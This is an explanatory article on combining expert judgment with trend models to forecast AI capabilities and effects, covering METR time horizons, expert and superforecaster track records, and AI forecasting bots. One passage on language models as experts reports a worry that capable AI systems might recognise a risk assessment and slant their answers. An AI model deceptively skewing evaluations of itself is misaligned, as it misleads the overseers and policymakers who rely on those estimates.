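# Combining expert judgment with statistical models to forecast AI progress and its effects

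## What is combined, and why AI is a hard case

A hybrid forecast combines human judgment with a statistical model. In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), the judgment comes from people who know the technology, or from generalists who have forecast other things well. The model is most often a trend extrapolation, which continues a curve fitted to past data. Researchers use such forecasts to estimate when AI systems will gain some ability, and how those systems will then affect work, the economy and daily life. To make a hybrid forecast, they choose the people, obtain probabilities or ranges from them by a formal procedure (expert elicitation), merge the answers by a stated rule (pooling) and combine the result with the model.

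Take one question: when will an AI system complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and succeed 80% of the time?

### Two answers to one question

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the usual yardstick in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The system's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The better-known 50% time horizon, where the curve crosses 50%, is a good deal longer. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long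 the AI system spends on it, which is usually several times shorter.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel the eight-hour question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's core as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) answered 2028, and the median member of the public answered 2037.

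When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours, so reaching 8 hours would take 2.4 doublings. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. If that trend continued, they would reach 8 hours in September 2027, 17 months after the survey opened. A doubling time of four months, which is closer to more recent estimates, gives February 2027. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Starting from that figure, a seven-month doubling time gives February 2027 and a four-month doubling time gives October 2026.

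The experts' median is therefore roughly three years later than the trend line implies. Their forecast for the end of 2026 helps explain the gap. The median answer for the longest 80% time horizon by then was 3.4 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of seven months, which matches the historical trend almost exactly. Going from there to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of at least 29 months. The experts seem to have expected the trend to continue through 2026 and then slow sharply, though this inference is loose because the two medians may come from different people. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but past data alone can't supply those reasons and a panel median doesn't reveal them.

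It is hard to tell even whether the milestone has already passed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, but this is a reconstruction from scores on a broader index of benchmarks, not a METR measurement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November update found that the best models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. If that week is a 50% time horizon, the 80% figure could still be under eight hours. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, while the longest 80% time horizon on record was an eighth of that. At the same ratio, a 50% time horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% time horizon of five hours.

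### What makes a forecast good

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event, such as a 30% chance that the eight-hour milestone arrives this year. For a quantity, forecasters usually give quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the best measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Suspecting that the trend had sped up, Cotra raised the median (the 50% quantile) to 24 hours, with a 20% quantile of around 15 hours and an 80% quantile of around 40.

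That is the simplest form of hybrid forecast, in which one person adjusts one trend line by hand. The adjustment was in the right direction but too small. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra was calling the software forecasts "much too conservative".

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Cotra gave a 60% probability to the range from 15 to 40 hours. If a calibrated forecaster gave many ranges at that probability, about six in ten should contain the outcome. Informativeness is separate from calibration. A range from one hour to a thousand would almost certainly have contained the answer, but it would have been useless for planning. The range from 15 to 40 hours is far more informative, whether or not it contains the answer.

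The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast by squaring its distance from the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. A score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, mentions experts who scored 0.07 on slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead. Anyone who answers 7.5% every time would also score 0.07 on a set of questions where about 7.5% of the events happen.

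All of this needs resolved questions (those whose answers are known). For example, nobody can score Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 until 31 December 2026.

### Why combine people and models

People know things that aren't in any dataset, such as which research direction has stalled or which company has just bought a great many chips. They can also notice that conditions have changed, as Cotra did, before enough data has accumulated to change a fitted curve. But their judgment is inconsistent. Sempere points out that forecasting platforms pay badly or not at all, and that the scoring rule at one of them, Metaculus, encouraged people to answer many questions, so each question gets little research. People also disagree for reasons that are hard to trace. In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026)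 observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI.

Unlike an expert, a statistical model always produces the same forecast from the same data. It also starts from base rates, or how often things have happened before, which people tend to neglect when they have a vivid story in mind. But it accounts only for what its builder put into it.

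Suppose an expert panel and a statistical model each miss the true date by 12 months on a typical question, sometimes early and sometimes late. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two dates misses by only about 8.5 months, because an early miss by one often offsets a late miss by the other. In general, the average typically misses by 12 × √((1 + ρ)/2) months, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. At ρ = 0.8 the miss is 11.4 months, so averaging is hardly worth the effort, and at ρ = 1 it doesn't reduce the error at all.

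Averaging can also be less accurate than using the better source alone. Averaging the 12-month source with one that typically misses by 36 months, again with unrelated errors, gives a forecast that typically misses by 19 months. Putting 90% of the weight on the better source reduces the miss to 11.4 months. Anyone combining forecasts therefore needs to know how accurate each source is and how far their errors overlap. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of research on joining human and machine forecasts, lists the handling of correlation as one of the field's significant gaps.

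The overlap may be large in forecasts about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them underestimated it, superforecasters' most of all. Averaging forecasts that are all too low gives another forecast that is too low. Adding a trend line helps only to the extent that it isn't too low for the same reason. There is some evidence from outside AI that combining judgment with models improves accuracy. The *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, reported a 10% gain in accuracy over human forecasts alone.

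The methods being combined are older than their combination. In the 1960s researchers at RAND made the Delphi method widely known, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. From the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke scored experts on questions whose answers the organisers already knew, and gave more weight to those who did well. From 2011 IARPA ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team identified the first superforecasters in those tournaments, also helped found the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

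### Why AI is a hard case

Forecasters of AI have few resolved questions to learn from, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved questions first among the field's weaknesses. A short record is a weak test of calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to 20 unrelated events, about 14 should happen, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. A forecaster who gives 70% to events that happen 55% or 85% of the time would often land in the same range. Questions about AI are also usually related, since one year of fast progress can push the answers to dozens of them in the same direction.

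Rare events make forecasters even harder to evaluate. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Forecasters who say 0% will have the better record until it happens, which may take decades. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, a forecaster who correctly said 2% every year would have a total Brier score of 0.98, and one who always said 0% would have 1.00, so the scores would barely distinguish them. Sempere also suspects that success on short-term questions teaches the wrong habits for long-term ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting the next three months of politics but may be bad advice for forecasting ten years of AI. Some of the questions people care about most, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late for the answer to be useful.

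Measurements of AI capabilities become less useful as systems improve. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, meaning that the best systems score near the top and the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. METR's suite had this problem in 2026. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and said the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. A factor of two is one doubling, so it moves a trend line's date by four to seven months each way. For Opus 4.6 the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster pace. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant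 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". METR has since added much longer tasks, which helps, but each new version of a benchmark also disrupts the series that forecasters were extrapolating. In spring 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates earlier, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a switch to a newer version of METR's data as one of the reasons.

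Another was that the trend itself seemed to be speeding up. They cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. A fitted curve is poor at detecting such a change early. METR fits an exponential because, on data up to March 2025, it matched far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because the data show no slowing. But METR acknowledges that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so the data cannot rule out the slowdown that the panel's experts seem to expect. The data also cannot rule out an acceleration, which could plausibly happen because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that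 anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. All else equal, doubling the pace would shorten a seven-month doubling time to three and a half months. Lifland and colleagues then moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Previously, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%.

Much of the evidence for that speed-up is held by a company with a stake in the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot redo the estimate and can only decide whether to trust METR. Expert panels on AI face the same difficulty, because many of the best-informed people work for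 firms whose value depends on the answer. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That is sensible, but leaving insiders out would remove some knowledge as well as a bias. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and they were more accurate than most people without a commercial stake.

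### Arrival and effect

The eight-hour question is about the arrival of a capability. AI's effect on the economy and society is a different forecasting target, which depends on whether people adopt the systems, at what price, under what rules and for which work. Forecasts of the two can differ by decades. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

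METR warns against interpreting an eight-hour time horizon as the ability to automate an eight-hour job. Its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. Their lengths are based on how long a newcomer would take, and an employee who knows the project would be quicker. Naam tries to estimate the gap between these tasks and real work. The reconstructed time horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal research work, which is therefore about 12 minutes at the same 80% success rate. This ratio is uncertain because it compares a reconstruction with a company's private estimate for quite different tasks. But a test on real work also suggests a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research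 group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities.

Forecasting AI's effects takes different questions and data from forecasting its progress. Murphy and colleagues report the panel's median forecasts that in 2030 AI will assist with 18% of US work hours, use 7% of US electricity and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. None of these numbers can be read off a curve of time horizons. Some questions about effects also have no natural measure, so someone will have to judge the outcome. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked where AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, and experts on average gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, the "technology of the century". Even the share of work automated, which seems easy to count, can mislead, because a new technology often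 replaces an activity without performing it. Sempere gives the example of the portable music player, which offered listeners something different from a concert and left the concert hall unchanged.

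## Choosing the forecasters: experts, generalists and AI systems

Anyone organising a forecast about AI can ask domain experts, superforecasters and, more recently, AI systems that do their own research and produce a probability. The natural way to choose among them is to check who has been right about AI before. Enough questions have now resolved to make that worth trying, although most of these forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress.

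### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, with incentives both for accuracy and for persuading others. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the superforecasters and the experts, despite the long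 debates and the incentives to persuade.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, including four from tests of AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
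| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the real AI outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is evidence for asking people who know the field, but the experts did worse than the superforecasters on the climate questions. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts forecast more technical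 progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, and this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Some of their lead on AI may therefore come from general optimism about technology rather than knowledge of the field, and four closely related questions aren't enough to tell which.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and the least accurate group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who did about as well as a participant at the tournament's third percentile.

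But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: forecast no change, or continue the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average participant to one in the top sixth. Even the median did not beat trend extrapolation, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. AI benchmark scores move quickly, and a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong for them. The comparison therefore supports showing every panel a trend line, but gives little reason to do without the panel.

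The organisers also wanted to know whether short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust. It did not, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

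### A survey of enthusiasts

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, says most were fairly junior AI professionals. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Although the sample was not balanced, its median forecasts for five benchmarks were good.

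| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

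Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The forecast for Cybench was the least accurate. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI guesses that many hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and that others thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their forecasts were not measurably more or less accurate.

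Outside the benchmarks the record is patchier. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to prove anything. (OpenAI scrapped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.)

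The forecasters' largest miss was on AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The questionnaire gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue multiplied by 4.8 in a year, which the forecasters did not foresee even though they were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone. They also overestimated how much the public would care, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem,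 when about 0.6% did.

### The expert panel and the mathematics problems

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began its surveys in the summer of 2025, so some of its first forecasts are already due, and AI systems have already passed the values forecast for some later dates. Todd, who joined the panel that August, has scored several of these forecasts. Todd's forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 was 32%, more than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies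 had $100 billion by July. AI systems passed the panel's forecast of time horizons in the spring. The mildest miss was on use at work, where most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%.

Todd traces the early errors to two mistakes. One was to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a steady exponential it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Fitting a curve would have avoided this. The other was to forecast progress halfway between the slow trend from before 2024 and the faster one that followed. A statistical model would not have helped with that, because anyone building one in early 2025 had to choose between the same two trends.

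The forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The median date was about 28 years too late. However, a researcher who gave a late median date could still have thought an early solution possible, so how badly each one did depends on the probability they gave to a solution within the first two years, which the survey's median doesn't show.

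Forecasters asked much later, with much better information, hardly did better. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public a question about the Millennium Prize problems. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution within the year.

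By October AI systems had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, as "pure fantasy". There was little gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and work that needs new ideas, though Todd had expected a wide one. In October First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems, with 24 hours for each system and no human help. The best system solved nine, and together the five solved all ten.

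Forecasts worded in ordinary language are often hard to judge right or wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The outcome was ambiguous, although the prediction had seemed plainly wrong after months of news about AI proving theorems.

### Is AI an exception?

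Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the methods that work in every other field seem to fail there, and the best forecasters underestimate it every year. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think there is any problem to explain.

The forecasters' record looks worse if their errors were independent than if they shared a cause. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities a chance of 1 in 500. But language models produced all four, and whatever made those models better at one test made them better at the others. In the extreme case where either all four outcomes happen or none do, the chance of all four is the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. Even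 the 1 in 43 result could be bad luck. The evidence favoring experts over superforecasters also weakens, from a factor of 65 to a factor of less than 4. The right figures must lie between these two cases, and the common cause suggests that they are well short of the independent case.

Similarly, the faster trend since 2024 could explain most of the later misses, including those on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue. If we count misses with the same cause as one surprise, the record may contain two or three surprises rather than a dozen. The 5% forecast from the summer of 2026 is harder to excuse, because the faster trend was obvious by then. Still, events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

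The forecasts also missed in both directions. Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI and the 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been none. They deserve only modest credit for this, since the no-change rule would have produced the same forecast. Todd judges that even the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers considered extreme, was only somewhat too fast, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

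Good forecasters have also been badly wrong about technologies other than AI. The superforecasters' figure for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises evidence from about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

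Calling AI an anomaly therefore claims too much. The habit Sempere warned about, expecting slow change, would explain much of the record. AI capabilities have grown at a steady rate, so someone who expects past trends to continue should expect large changes every year. AI Digest's respondents generally had no special record as forecasters. They did well on benchmarks largely because they expected growth to continue, and badly on revenue when growth sped up.

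### AI systems as members of the panel

AI systems can now forecast too. They cost little, answer within the hour and can take on thousands of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on its ForecastBench, which has dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from time series such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events.

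In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which doesn't reject equality or establish it. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

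Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, replied in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is still sound. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They usually argue in teams and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams did consistently better than individuals. Since then, AI developers have had two years to improve their systems. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

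Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying. Entrants on ForecastBench can see the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how much the entrants added to the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard would have scored at least as well by submitting the price given in the question set. No entry demonstrably beat the market after a correction for running 527 tests at once.

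Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both beat the market by similar margins. The 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, against 0.100 for the market, a lead of 0.017. Cassi's lead was 0.022. The 0.005 difference between these leads is tiny compared with the uncertainty, since each has a 95% interval about 0.034 wide. The two also answered different questions, so the comparison assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. *Beyond Brier* (2026) reports weaker results for AI systems in general. On ForecastBench questions up to May 2026, leading language models added almost nothing to the market price, and superforecasters added at least ten times as much, although the human figure again rests on one round.

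Metaculus avoids the problem of old human scores by running a live contest between human forecasters and AI bots. For the spring 2026 season, it chose ten professional forecasters ("Pros") by their past record and ten bots by their scores on questions the Pros did not answer. It then pooled each team's forecasts on 99 shared questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. For a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* is the bot team's probability and *p* is the Pro team's. A negative score means the Pros did better.

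In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.0 against the Pros. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports an average of −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. For the following season, Wilson (2026) reports −0.26 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which is far from statistically significant. If the Pros had typically put 70% on what then happened, these three scores would correspond to bots that put 57%, 69.1% and 69.8% on it. Individually, the Pros still look stronger, though less so than before. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

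Adding more bots made the team worse. In the summer, all 274 bots pooled scored −12.08, which in the same example means a forecast of 62% where the ten best bots would have given 69.8%. In the spring, too, Metaculus found that teams of two and teams of ten scored about the same, and that larger teams did worse as weaker bots were added. In the 2022 tournament, the pooled median did much better than the typical participant, but the organisers had selected every participant, whereas almost anyone can enter a bot. Good bots are also often built on the same model, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Of the ten best-placed bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey, all used one of OpenAI's models from GPT-5.2 onwards, and nine used GPT-5.4.

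The choice of AI system matters. A specialised system from the company Preseen came third in the open Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, behind two people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A plainer bot that Metaculus built from an ordinary Claude model came 33rd of 1,130 participants in the spring cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that only 54 participants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and that the bot also ranked 33rd among them.

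These contests are weak evidence about the forecasts that matter most here. The spring questions all resolved within about five months and covered topics from petrol prices to elections. Alexander reports that on AI progress, AI forecasters have made the same underestimates as people, including the 5% for a Millennium Prize problem. One likely reason appears in the instructions Metaculus gives its own bots, which include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice in a tournament where two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolve No, but it would make forecasts too low for a benchmark whose scores double in a year.

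AI systems also have trouble with conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if a given party wins an election. Anyone who wants to compare AI policies needs such forecasts. Alexander writes that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters. The systems also make some of the same mistakes as people. De Neufville writes that they sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that another forecaster would make.

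### Language models in place of experts

A language model can also answer an elicitation questionnaire in the role of an expert, such as a computer security specialist, rather than research the question as a forecaster would. The appeal is mostly practical, because human experts are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists considered where the numbers in a risk model should come from. They regarded human domain experts as the most valid source, but people who know both the domain and how AI is developing are even harder to find than other experts. The participants were unsure whether superforecasters could take their place. Someone who is good at forecasting elections may not know how much a language model helps an attacker with a particular step of a cyberattack.

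A second use of a language model is to supply the prior distribution for a Bayesian statistical model. The prior describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before the data come in, and the statistical model then updates it with the data. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data. If the prior is bell-shaped and exactly as precise as the data, the final estimate is halfway between the prior's mean and the estimate from the data alone. Data on AI questions are often so scarce that the result depends mostly on the prior, which gives whoever writes it great influence.

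The evidence that language models can generate good priors comes mainly from other fields. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a method by Capstick and colleagues in which a language model generates priors for simple predictive models, and experts can improve them by adding what they know in ordinary language. Capstick and colleagues validated it on well-structured tasks where the truth is known, such as clinical classification. Selby and colleagues also obtained informative priors from language models, and found that giving the model an expert persona helped. But different language models gave inconsistent answers, and the priors leaned towards contexts that are common in the training data, which are very different from a new kind of AI-enabled attack.

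Quarks and colleagues had language models estimate cybersecurity risks. The estimates were coherent with one another and moved in plausible directions, but nobody knows whether they were right, because there were no outcomes to check them against. Some researchers have found a high correlation between a language model's estimates and those of human experts, which Jackson and colleagues call promising. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correlation can be high even when every estimate is too low, and expert groups disagree so much about AI risk that agreement with one of them proves little. If experts and superforecasters have both underestimated AI, a model that faithfully imitates either group will underestimate it too.

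Asking language models how dangerous language models are is also circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and slant their answers. They want any estimates from models to go through the same structured procedure as human estimates, with people overseeing it. They also note that policymakers may trust a human expert more, even when the model is at least as accurate.

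### Who belongs on a panel

Domain experts have forecast AI capabilities more accurately than superforecasters, though the gap is smaller than it appears in the raw numbers. This record does not support a panel of experts alone, because superforecasters were as accurate across the whole 2022 tournament and more accurate where experts were too enthusiastic about a technology. An organiser who can afford both groups should use both, and give them the current trend, its starting value and the date of that value before they answer. AI Digest's revenue question shows how much error an outdated starting value can cause.

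Questions about AI's effects need different experts from questions about AI progress. Someone who builds language models may have no particular insight into how quickly hospitals will buy them. LEAP's second survey had 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks, a mix that suits questions about adoption better than questions about benchmarks. No test has yet shown which of these professions forecasts AI's effects best, so how many of each to include is a matter of judgment.

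AI systems now forecast well enough to join the panel for short-run questions with plenty of data. A handful is enough if the organiser selects them by their performance on a separate set of questions and prefers systems built on different underlying models. Five bots that share a model should count as closer to one member than to five. Recording whether a system had seen a market price or the other panellists' answers is also useful, since a forecast copied from either adds no information. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recommends "Superforecasters plus AI", which seems reasonable for questions of a few months, but the two may share a bias about AI progress over several years. Language models playing experts are useful for drafting ranges and finding assumptions that the humans forgot, but nothing so far justifies including their answers in the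 combined forecast.

On long-run questions, the forecast can depend on who is on the panel. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If a panel were made up only of people with one of these two views, moving 10% of the seats from the sceptics to the concerned would raise the average by about two percentage points, more than 16 times the sceptics' estimate. Since short-run accuracy doesn't show which group forecasts long-run questions better, an organiser has no neutral way to set the shares. Murphy and colleagues track experts, superforecasters and the public separately, and on questions like this one the separate figures are more informative than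 any average of them.

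## Writing the questions and collecting probabilities

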